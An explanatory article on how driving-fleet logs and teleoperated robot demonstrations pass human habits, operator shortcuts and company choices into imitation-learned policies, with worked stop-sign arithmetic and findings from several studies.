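# What interaction data from deployed fleets reveals about the values embedded in robot policies

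## What do fleet records contain, and how can they carry values?

Cars and robots deployed among people keep fleet logs, which record what the machine sensed, what action followed, and who or what was in control. Developers train new software on these logs, often by having it copy the people in them, so it can learn their habits as well as their skills. For example, software that copies a driver who rolls through stop signs may learn to do the same. Researchers study the logs to find out which habits the software has picked up and what priorities its behaviour shows.

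On 23 July 2024, a learner in a German driving-school car approached a stop sign before merging with traffic from the left. The 69-second approach is episode 39 of Learning to Drive, a public dataset from the company Yaak. According to Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, six cameras film all around the car, satellite positioning gives its location and heading, and a motion sensor measures its movement. The car's electronics supply speed, accelerator and brake, steering angle, turn signal and gear. Yaak reduces everything to ten samples a second, so the episode has 690 frames. Another field labels the driver "STUDENT"; in other episodes the label is "EXPERT", which means a driving instructor.

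Yaak added some fields later. It matched the position trace to OpenStreetMap, a public map, and used a language model to help write the episode's instruction, which is to drive up to the stop sign and then merge when you have right of way. The episode also has a task label, "Follow the waypoints while adhering to traffic rules and regulations", which Yaak set identically for every episode. The label would be the same if the learner had crossed the line at walking pace. The speed column could show whether the learner stopped, but only once someone has decided how slow counts as stopped. In one of Yaak's examples for its search tool, the phrase "stop at the stop sign" is translated into a stop-sign tag from the map plus a speed below 5 km/h, so a car rolling through at 4 km/h would count as having stopped.

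Yaak calls the field that identifies the driver "policy". In machine learning, a policy is usually something narrower, the learned function that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour in demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person performing the task. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, describes the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a neural network whose learned behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide which driving is high quality, so a company's judgement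 enters the data before training starts.

### The kinds of record

What a log can reveal about people's standards depends on who was acting, and on whose instructions.

| Record | What it can show about people's standards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving by customers | What people ordinarily do in traffic | Whether they approve of it |
| Driving by paid staff | What drivers do under professional rules | How they drive off duty |
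| Driving by the policy itself | How other road users behave around it | Where the policy's own habits came from |
| Takeovers | When a person wanted something different | Why |
| Remote assistance | How staff resolve cases the policy cannot | Whether the choice was theirs or the company's |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | How operators do a task with given equipment | How they would do it by hand |
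| Reviewers' labels | The standard the labeller applied | Whether the driver shared it |

Customers' manual driving comes closest to everyday conduct, since nobody has told these drivers how to behave for the recording. But the sample is skewed, because Tesla owners choose when to switch the assistance system on. In North America in 2025, about 63 per cent of miles driven with it on were on highways, against 46 per cent of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Tesla also acknowledges it cannot directly sort its fleet-wide data by traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity. Frequent late braking in the manual logs may therefore be due to the drivers or to city streets at rush hour.

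Professional driving follows a clearer standard. Yaak's instructors have more than 10,000 hours of teaching experience, and the company treats their driving as free of mistakes, whereas its learners have 10 to 50 hours at the wheel and known faults. At work, instructors drive as an examiner would want, which may differ from how they drive off duty. Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe is a mixed case because company drivers supervised with the system engaged. It covered about 756,000 miles this way in 2025, and the data reflects the drivers' standards mainly through when they intervened.

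When a policy drives, the log contains no human demonstration of the car's own motion. Such logs are essential for checking what the policy does. Training a new policy on them is risky because it would learn from its predecessor, and the data would no longer link habits that began with human drivers to any human driver.

The field that records who was in control is therefore important. Tesla collects manual and assisted driving data through the same telemetry pipelines, which makes the two easy to compare but, without that field, easy to confuse. Published totals can also leave the distinction unclear. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it was unclear whether the count included supervised driving.

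A takeover is a moment when a person overrides or corrects a policy that is in control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers, each recorded in a 20-second clip with road video, speed, steering, pedal inputs, the state of the assistance system and the motion it was planning. In 65.6 per cent of the analysed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so control did not pass cleanly from one to the other. The reason for a takeover is even harder to infer, and often it is not dissatisfaction with the policy's driving. Wang and Zhou set aside planned turns and lane changes, stops at lights and signs that the system could not handle, and unclear cases, which left 6,206 clips, or 38 per cent.

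In remote assistance, a person at a distance advises or directs a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation alone. Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needs teleoperators as well as cars to expand. A log of the teleoperators' choices would mix personal judgement with company procedure, and a reader could not separate the two from the log alone.

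Robots that handle objects have far fewer everyday users to copy, so developers collect demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The equipment affects the recorded movements. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an operator whose video feed lags behind the robot. The arm overshoots, and the operator pauses and then corrects it. The grasp succeeds, and the detour stays in the demonstration. The lag produced that detour, so it is not evidence of a preference.

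Labels need as much scrutiny as the driving itself. Tesla's *Safety Score* rates owners on their manual driving but gives 100 to every mile driven with the assistance system engaged. If *p* is the share of miles driven with the system and *s* is the manual score, the combined score is 100*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. An owner with a manual score of 80 who uses the system for half the distance gets 90, regardless of how the system drove. A model trained to predict the combined score would reproduce Tesla's decision to give its own product a perfect score.

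### Norms, values and errors

A log records regularities in conduct, but a regularity is a norm only if people treat it as a standard, whether as written law or unwritten custom. Braking too late on wet roads is a misjudgement, even if ten thousand drivers do it. Drivers enforce a norm when they honk at a car that waits too long at an empty junction. Speed and pedal traces capture plenty of the late braking but almost none of the honking, so showing that people think a common behaviour is right usually requires evidence from outside the log.

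A value, in a robot policy, is a stable trade-off shown in the policy's choices. The plainest example is time against caution. Suppose a full stop at a junction takes four seconds and creeping through takes two. Creeping through saves two seconds but leaves the car two fewer seconds to notice a cyclist. Better cameras can reduce the risk, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable to save two seconds. Two developers with identical sensors and traffic forecasts could choose differently, and their cars would then be equally skilled but have different priorities, which is why the trade-off counts as a value. The trade-off must be stable because a car that creeps through once may have made a mistake, while a car that does so at junction after junction, and less often when pedestrians are near, is consistently trading risk against delay.

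The word "value" here describes a pattern in a robot's choices and doesn't imply inner experience, such as feeling hurried. Similarly, anyone can see from a railway timetable's printed times how it trades speed against slack, without assuming that the timetable has feelings.

The same pattern can have different causes. A car may fail to stop because its policy copied drivers who roll through stop signs, because the company chose a setting that permits rolling, or because the cameras missed the sign. Missing the sign is an error that involves no trade-off, but all three cases can produce the same speed trace. Logs that include the system's intended motion, as Wang and Zhou's do, help narrow down the cause. If the car planned to stop but didn't, its controls were at fault. If it never planned to stop, an investigator would next need to find out whether it had detected the sign, and then whether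 the behaviour came from the training data or from a deliberate setting.

### How unwanted conduct enters the data

Some of the behavior that developers don't want to copy breaks a written rule. The standard example is a driver who rolls through a stop sign. Because the rule is written and the sign is mapped, a program can search for violations once someone has set the speed below which a car counts as stopped.

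Local custom is harder to handle because it can contradict the written rule. On many roads, traffic moves faster than the posted limit, and a driver who keeps to the limit stands out. Tesla has openly asked European regulators for an exemption that would let its system exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. The habit comes from human drivers, but the company chose to seek permission for its system to follow it. A developer who deleted all speeding from the training data would also delete this custom and whatever the policy might have learned about merging into fast traffic.

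An operator shortcut is a way of finishing a task faster or more easily by skipping a step or precaution the task's owner wanted. Suppose a teleoperator must choose which of a robot's two arms should reach for an object outside the cameras' view. Glancing across the room is faster than moving the cameras to search for the object, so the operator does that. The demonstration then shows the correct arm moving but omits the search that would justify the choice, so a policy that has only the camera images must guess which arm to use. The glance is legal, and the finished demonstration looks like a success.

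### Scale and ownership

Tesla's figures indicate how much driving a fleet of cars does. In 2025 its customers drove about 25.0 billion miles manually in North America and 8.9 billion in Europe, counting only cars with active safety features. The current version of the assistance system drove another 1.9 billion miles in North America, about four and a half times the 2024 figure. These figures measure distance driven, not the smaller amount of video that Tesla keeps or trains on. In May 2026, Carscoops reported that the system had passed 10 billion supervised miles in total, with more than a million equipped vehicles on the road. In November, Sina Auto (2026) carried a Tesla statement that owners worldwide had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or 17 billion miles, with assistance.

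Waymo's fleet is far smaller and drives without anyone at the wheel. Waymo counts 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By October it had roughly 4,000 cars.

Data from manipulation robots is measured in hours. Maniformer, whose project page is on the website of the robot maker AgiBot, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collected across more than 20,000 tasks. That is about 100 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, but it is still far less than the driving data. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's North American manual mileage for 2025 alone would come to more than 800 million hours.

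The companies that run the fleets hold nearly all of this data and publish mostly totals. The downloadable files in one release (Waymo, 2025) covered miles by location, crashes, and comparisons with human benchmarks. California's regulator also publishes counts of rides and miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these counts to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, with nearly half of the miles driven without a passenger. Outsiders can use such figures to compare crash rates in Phoenix with those of human drivers, but not to find out how long the cars wait at a stop sign.

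Only small amounts of data detailed enough for that question are public. Waymo has released research datasets, but Yaak's comparison of open driving data lists Waymo's as having camera images and no driver control inputs. Wang and Zhou's 16,446 takeover clips total about 91 hours. Hugging Face's *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025) puts the driving-school dataset at more than 5,000 hours and 90 terabytes, from 30 German cities. Yaak's full collection is five times larger than its planned release, and the company has invited outsiders to search the unreleased part and nominate episodes for publication.

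## How does imitation turn a habit into a policy?

A developer can train a policy from a fleet log by cutting the log into pairs. Each pair joins a situation *s*, such as the camera images and the car's speed at one instant, to the action *a* that the driver took. The policy π gives every action a probability in every situation, written π(*a*|*s*). Behaviour cloning adjusts π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective in essentially this form:

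maximise Σ log π(*a*|*s*), summed over all pairs in the log

In any given situation, the best possible policy takes each action exactly as often as the drivers did, whether or not the action was legal or wise. To see why, suppose drivers faced a situation *s* on *n* occasions and took action *a* on *nₐ* of them. Giving *a* slightly more probability raises the sum at a rate of *nₐ*/π(*a*|*s*), but the probabilities must add up to one, so another action must lose the same amount. At the optimum no such transfer helps, so the rate is the same for every action, which happens only when π(*a*|*s*) = *nₐ*/*n*.

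Researchers usually call the people in the log "experts", but the label may not reflect how they drive. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, made extra "expert demonstrations" from cars near the recording vehicle. They kept cars that stayed in view, within 50 metres and on the drivable road, and favoured the ones that turned most. None of these steps checks whether the driver obeyed the law. The planner they used scores its finished plans on whether they follow the rules, but engineers wrote that check, and the policy did not learn it from the drivers.

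A real network can't keep a separate tally for each situation, because no two camera images are identical. It pools similar situations, so it matches the drivers' frequencies only approximately, and only for the kinds of situation it can distinguish. If drivers stopped fully only when a police car was in view, a good enough policy would learn to do the same.

### A thousand stop signs

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a stop sign at an empty junction. Drivers stopped fully in 5 of them and passed the line at 5 mph in the other 995. The 0.5 per cent rate of full stops is based on a figure reported for human drivers, while the passing speed is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

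The developer chooses how a perfectly trained policy turns probabilities into movement, and that choice affects what the policy does at the next sign. If it samples, drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, it stops fully about 5 times in 1,000. If it always takes the most probable action, it never makes the lawful stop, because passing is more probable at every sign. This happens even though its probabilities fit the log perfectly.

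Many policies output a number, such as a speed, instead of a set of probabilities. Rahmani and colleagues explain that the usual measure of error for these policies is the squared difference from the recorded action. If a policy picks a single speed *v* for the sign, its total error is 5*v*² + 995(*v* − 5)². The error is smallest when *v* is the average of the recorded speeds, 4.975 mph. No driver in the log went at that speed. The five full stops lower the policy's speed by 0.025 mph.

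A developer who wants more full stops can count each one several times in training. To get 99 per cent full stops, the five full stops must have 99 times the total weight of the 995 passes, so each must count 99 × 995 / 5 = 19,701 times.

| Weight of each full stop | Full stops if the policy samples | Commonest action | Speed under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Pass | 4.98 mph |
| 15 | 7.0% | Pass | 4.65 mph |
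| 200 | 50.1% | Full stop | 2.49 mph |
| 19,701 | 99.0% | Full stop | 0.05 mph |

In the row for 200, the choice of output determines whether the same data produces a policy that always stops, one that stops half the time, or one that creeps through at a speed nobody drove. At the highest weight, nearly everything the policy learns about stop signs comes from five approaches. If those five drivers also drove close to the kerb, the policy will probably do that too.

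Robot policies in use may come closer to always taking the most common action than their training objective suggests. Lazzati and colleagues note that current methods aim to model the demonstrators' full range of behaviour, yet policies of the type they trained rarely show several distinct ways of acting in one situation. A car trained that way would be more likely to pass the sign the same way each time than to vary in the same proportions as the drivers.

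### Rules that matter in few frames

The stop-sign log contains only approaches to signs, whereas most frames from ordinary driving show a car keeping its lane at a steady speed. Training tries to reduce the average error over all frames, called the training loss, so a policy can have a low loss while handling junctions badly.

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how well a driving model learns the traffic-light rule by copying recorded paths. Hard braking makes up about 1.5 per cent of frames in their driving data, and pulling away from rest about 2.8 per cent. Their basic model predicts the car's path from half a second of front-camera video, the car's recent motion and its route. They trained it on roughly 1.65 million frames, and the only training target for each frame was the path the driver took next.

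They then changed the training but kept the data and the path-predicting network the same. One change gave frames followed by braking or acceleration up to 15 times the weight. The other trained the model to output the colour of the relevant light and the position of the stop line, using labels from the car's existing perception software.

| Training | Path crosses the line on red | Path stops on green | Speed error at the line |
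|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| With light and line reports | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| With reports and extra weight | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The policy learned most of the rule from imitation alone, since its predicted path stayed behind the line in about 93 per cent of the relevant frames. Adding explicit information about the light barely improved on this. The gain on red also came with a slightly larger increase in needless stops on green, so the training added some caution but also caused delay.

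This test counts a crossing only if the recorded driver stayed behind the line, so each one departs from what the driver did at that moment. Late braking is a likely reason, but a policy that had learned to run red lights from other frames would produce the same count. The differences are also small, and Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error. They also did not measure rule-keeping with the extra weight alone. The model only predicted paths for recorded scenes, so an early mistake could not change its later inputs.

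The usual measure of accuracy, the average error in the car's position over the first three seconds of the predicted path, would not have shown the trade-off. That error fell from 27 to 25 centimetres near traffic lights and by the same amount elsewhere.

A policy can also have a high average score while failing one rule every time. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a policy on about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They checked its actions on some 3,600 other images against rules based on the UK Highway Code. After imitation alone, it passed 92.9 per cent of the checks. It always kept to a suitable speed in clear weather and on wet roads, but did so only 43.6 per cent of the time on icy roads. It never slowed as required for pedestrians who had priority.

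Dagda and colleagues trace the result on ice to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rule. A rule-based program produced them, so the policy inherited a gap in the program's code rather than a human habit. The result for pedestrians is harder to explain. The program's speed control reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead, which is different from slowing for someone waiting at a crossing. The policy may have failed to learn the rule, or it may have had few examples to learn from. It also imitated the program only roughly overall, with an average throttle error of 47 per cent, so the demonstrations can't explain everything it did wrong.

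### Copying a cue instead of a reason

A policy can match the log closely and still have learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, because the light and the braking nearly always occur together in the log. On the road, it fails to start braking because the light stays off until it brakes.

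"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes video game experiments in which the previous action was printed on the screen as a small number. In Pong, policies that could see the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better but played worse. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, where policies that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than policies without it. When driving, the policies with the past path averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for those without it, although both collision counts varied widely.

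The same confusion can distort a norm. Suppose drivers slow down outside a school because children are on the pavement, and a row of parked cars is always there at the same time. A policy that slows for parked cars fits the log of their driving just as well as one that slows for children, but it wouldn't slow for the children on a day when the cars weren't there.

Manipulation policies can turn an operator's routine into a rule in the same way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which robots pack a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator consistently packed one of them first. The policies learned this order as a requirement, though the operator had followed it only for convenience. When the testers varied the task, the policies failed to track which steps were complete,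 although they had the skills to carry out the right ones.

Seven years after de Haan's paper, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Their examples include driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that repeat their previous action. Researchers have mostly fixed these failures one at a time, and they disagree about the cause. One earlier paper that Guo and colleagues cite denied that causal confusion was the problem and attributed the failures to the policy's own actions, which lead it into situations unlike those in the data.

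More data can help when a misleading cue only happens to accompany an action, because eventually one will appear without the other. Guo and colleagues prove that more data doesn't help in the case they study. They add a small network that corrects the movements of a larger, fixed policy, and train it to predict the human's action minus the larger policy's action. If the small network also receives the larger policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. They therefore withhold that input.

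In other cases, the record omits the reason for an action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that makes a driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. The reason is especially likely to be missing when a driver makes an exception to a rule. For example, a driver might cross a solid line because a police officer outside the camera's view is waving traffic around an accident. The log then contains what looks like an unprovoked violation. A policy trained on it will either give crossing solid lines a small probability everywhere or associate the manoeuvre with something the cameras did record, such as a line of slow traffic.

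### Leaving the recorded road

Small errors can also compound because a policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. A policy that errs with probability ε at each step, as measured in situations the expert visits, can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. It has *T* chances to make a first error, each with a probability of about ε, and that error may put it in a situation absent from the log, where it can get all the remaining steps wrong.

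A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 during a ten-second approach to a junction. If it gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and its errors don't affect later decisions, it will average 0.1 errors per approach. If each error can lead to more, the average could reach 10 in the worst case. Careful drivers worsen the shortage of recovery examples because they are seldom badly placed in the lane.

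Errors in continuous movement can grow even faster. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially when a policy chooses one action at a time. In systems that are stable on their own, committing to a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, limits this growth.

Lazzati and colleagues studied why action chunks work so well in practice and found that one reason is people's delayed reactions. In 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, a demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from what the cameras had shown ten steps earlier, and harder to predict from the current view. A policy that fits this data well reproduces the delay, even though the delay is a habit and hardly a norm.

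Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The developer lets the policy act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow in proportion to *T* rather than its square. But the answers still come from the same kind of person, so if the expert rolls through stop signs, DAgger trains the policy to do the same reliably, even when the car is badly positioned in its lane.

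A learned planner can also crash in ways that have little to do with how people drive. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) took UniAD, an end-to-end system whose planner learned from human driving, and replaced only that planner with hand-written ones. In a photorealistic simulator, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes these crashes to the planner rather than to perception. Some involved a stationary car in plain view. Such crashes are poor evidence of a priority in the policy or of how the drivers it learned from behaved.

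### Courtesy, caution and noise

Policies trained without human examples show what imitation contributes besides spreading faults. In self-play, copies of one policy drive among each other in simulation and learn from rewards by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies this way on a map of Tartu in Estonia and tested them in the CARLA simulator. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car had no need to interact with one. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

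These policies had no human driver to copy, yet they treated an empty junction much as the drivers in the invented log did. Sisask and colleagues think their own choice of rewards caused this. Their map did not distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, so they treated every line as a give-way line and set no penalty for crossing it. A rolling stop is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless an investigator knows how the developer trained the car.

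Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of imitation to self-play in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their reward gave a point for reaching the destination and took one away for crashing or leaving the road. Policies trained on this reward alone drove very fast and through narrow gaps. The researchers then trained a separate policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. In tests among replayed human traffic, the self-play policy was at fault for a collision in 0.7 per cent of runs, down from 2.1 per cent.

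The researchers judged from videos that the new policies also left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish a run, up from 38. Nobody had written a reward for any of this behavior. The policies learned it because it was regular in the recorded driving, and they would learn rolling stops the same way if those were regular too.

The courteous driving that the policy imitated may have come from Waymo's staff or from its software. Cornelisse and colleagues call the 30 minutes of examples human driving, but they took them only from the path of the "self-driving car" in each scene of a Waymo dataset. The replayed traffic also could not react to the policy, so the test shows that the policy accommodates recorded drivers, but not how live drivers would respond to it.

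Some bad habits disappear in training. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who is usually right but sometimes acts at random. A model trained on this expert can outperform the expert if it samples at a low "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely action. The expert's random errors are spread over many wrong actions, so the right action remains the most likely.

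Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea by training a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew as little as a fifth of the facts and got the rest wrong independently. At temperature zero, where the model always gives its likeliest answer, it got more than 80 per cent of the facts right. At temperature one, which keeps the learned probabilities as they are, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Abreu and colleagues add that real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't be relied on to remove.

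Their experiments concern facts in text, but the same arithmetic applies to driving. If some drivers brake a little early and others a little late, a policy trained on squared error brakes at a time near the middle. But if nearly all of them brake late on wet roads, the policy does too. It can lose a courtesy that only a few drivers show as easily as it loses a rare mistake.

Lowering the temperature can therefore make a shared habit worse. In the stop-sign log, rolling passes outnumber full stops by 199 to one. A temperature of one half squares those odds, so the sampling policy makes a full stop in about one of every 40,000 approaches instead of 5 of every 1,000. If the log had instead held 995 full stops and 5 rolling passes, the same temperature would have made rolling passes just as rare.

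## What shortcuts do teleoperators leave in demonstrations?

Teleoperators at one company use the same equipment and work towards the same targets, so they are likely to develop similar habits. Imitation learning tends to keep the habits that teleoperators share, so their working conditions can affect how the robots behave later.

Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco startup Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* described his routine in June 2026. He moves mechanical controllers to make nearby robot arms lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then checks for spills, tips the coffee back by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. When he spills, he deletes the recording. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of training data.

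### Controls, delay and touch

With some controllers, the operator has to stop moving the robot's arms and switch modes to bend its waist or turn its head. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* measured the resulting delay with two tasks and 30 runs of each set-up. When operators used the hand controllers for everything, they took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. The same task took 16.7 seconds when software positioned the waist and the operator's headset steered the base and head. With the slower set-up, an operator in a hurry has a reason to skip any movement the task doesn't require, such as leaning the robot forward for a better look.

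The robot's build can also force extra movements. Maniformer used models of 25 two-armed robots to calculate how many tool angles each could reach over a work table. Humanoid arms covered 52 per cent of the downward angles, and arms fixed to the table covered 80 per cent. Letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 centimetres, as a bending waist would, made the reachable area 3.4 to 5.5 times larger. A tool 10 centimetres longer reached about 39 per cent more positions but pushed the joints closer to their limits. These figures come from geometry and don't measure operators' effort, but they show where an operator would have to reposition the robot or accept an awkward grip.

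Delay makes fine work much slower. In a simulated test, operators took about 13 seconds on average to move the robot's hand to a 2-centimetre target. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled that to 26 seconds, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Each condition had only ten trials, but the effect is large. An operator can save much of that time by closing the gripper on a rough guess instead of waiting for the delayed picture to update.

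Most hand controllers also give the operator no sense of touch. Whether that matters depends partly on how the robot handles resistance. Under stiff position control, the motors keep pushing towards the commanded position even if something is in the way, while under compliant control they give a little on contact. An experienced operator opened doors, wiped a whiteboard and carried boxes with both. Every trial succeeded with compliant control, compared with 80 to 87 per cent with stiff control. In representative runs, the peak force at the door was 34.6 newtons with compliant control and 120.5 newtons, about the weight of 12 kilograms, with stiff control.

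Most of the stiff robot's attempts still worked, so a test that checks only whether the door opened would accept a demonstration in which the robot wrenched it. Tasks like this, which clearly need compliant control, took up 18.5 per cent of the time in Maniformer's collection records.

A virtual-reality headset lets operators look around by turning their heads, but it is hard to wear for long. In Maniformer's small device test, people felt discomfort after about 19 minutes on average with a headset, compared with about 62 minutes with an ordinary screen. An operator who feels sick may look around less, which would leave fewer checks in the recording.

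### Quotas, pay and accepted episodes

Encord relies partly on the operator to judge whether a recording is good. Flores told the Miami Herald that the company typically wants no mistakes, and that more than three in a row within 15 seconds spoil the data. He checks for spills himself, so he decides whether a drip counts, and he would have to repeat the pour if it did. Deleting the spills also leaves the policy's training data with no examples of a spill or of anyone wiping one up.

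In Business Insider's *Inside the glass-walled Tesla lab where workers train the Optimus robot*, five current and former workers say Tesla requires at least four hours of usable video per eight-hour shift. Tesla grades the quality and quantity of their data on an online dashboard and can penalise them for unsatisfactory footage. This requirement is weak evidence about teleoperation, because Tesla told workers in June 2025 that it was moving away from remote control. Since then they have mostly worn cameras and recorded their own movements.

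The shortcuts that help an operator meet a quota depend on what the quota counts. A worker who needs four hours of footage gains nothing by wiping a table faster, but does gain by spending less time between recordings, when someone might tidy the scene or check the equipment. A target counted in finished items would reward speed during the recording. Maniformer tracks successful items per hour, and six of its operators improved from about 180–400 to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks, or roughly one item every four seconds at the higher rate. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes experienced operators as moving several parts of the robot at once, but does not check whether the faster operators had also dropped any precautions.

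A robot trainer in Hubei, China, told Xinhua Silk Road that he produces usable data for about three and a half hours of his eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. His job differs from the one at Tesla, but judging by his figure, a four-hour minimum could leave little slack.

The advertised wages are hourly, which alone gives nobody a reason to rush. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla offered up to $48 an hour in 2024 to collectors in motion-capture suits and headsets. *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) describes an advertisement for people to operate four-legged robots on routes through the city. Pressure to rush is more likely to come from targets and performance reviews. Tesla cut dozens of data collectors after its reviews in September 2025.

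Instructions can shape the recordings as much as pay does. Tesla's workers follow a thick manual that keeps changing, and reviewers comment on their body angles. Some workers spent weeks repeatedly taking one step, wiping a table and returning to a set pose. If Optimus wipes tables in an unusually uniform way, the manual is a more likely cause than a common human habit.

If a training centre's procedure leaves out a check, everyone who follows it will leave out the same check, so a single rule can affect a very large number of recordings. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) describes a centre in Beijing where nearly 200 trainers work with 100 humanoid robots. Chinese local governments have reportedly set up dozens of training centres (SiliconANGLE, *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots*, 2026).

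### What the trained policies kept

Maniformer also trained policies on flawed demonstrations and ran them on real robots. In one experiment, a block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Some operators could see the block directly. Others saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was. A third group made the robot lean over and look before they chose a hand.

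| How operators chose the hand | Policy chose the right hand | Policy completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position in advance | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies did about as well as choosing a hand at random, which would be right half the time. With 30 trials per condition, a gap this wide is convincing. The policies needed to look for the block, a step operators could skip when they already knew where it was.

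The other experiment tested the effects of wasted movement. The team trained four policies, each on 100 demonstrations, to move a block with one arm and then the other. It replaced some of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours, in which the robot's wrists travelled 33 per cent farther on average.

| Share of demonstrations with detours | Wrist path in demonstrations | Wrist path of policy | Policy's time to finish |
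|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

From the first row to the last, the policies kept about 90 per cent of the extra distance but only about 45 per cent of the extra jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in acceleration. Training therefore smoothed the motion more than it shortened the route. Even a minority of poor demonstrations can slow a policy considerably, as nearly half of the total slowdown appears in the 20 per cent row.

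Even the policy trained only on clean demonstrations moved its wrists 11 centimetres farther than the operators had. The operators didn't teach it that extra distance, so an auditor would be wrong to blame every detour on them. The experiments used one type of policy and a few tasks, and some relied on a single training run, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere.

Some faults in the data come from calibration errors rather than from people or company policy. When the robot's joint sensors had a different zero point from those used to collect the data, all 30 trials failed. A robot that misses its target for this reason may look careless.

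### Scoring operators as they work

An operator's skill affects the policy trained on their demonstrations. In 2021 Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a collection of manipulation tasks with demonstrations from one proficient operator and from six operators of mixed ability. Policies trained on the mixed group's demonstrations generally succeeded less often. The comparison concerned skill and task success, so it can't show whether any of the six took risks that the others avoided.

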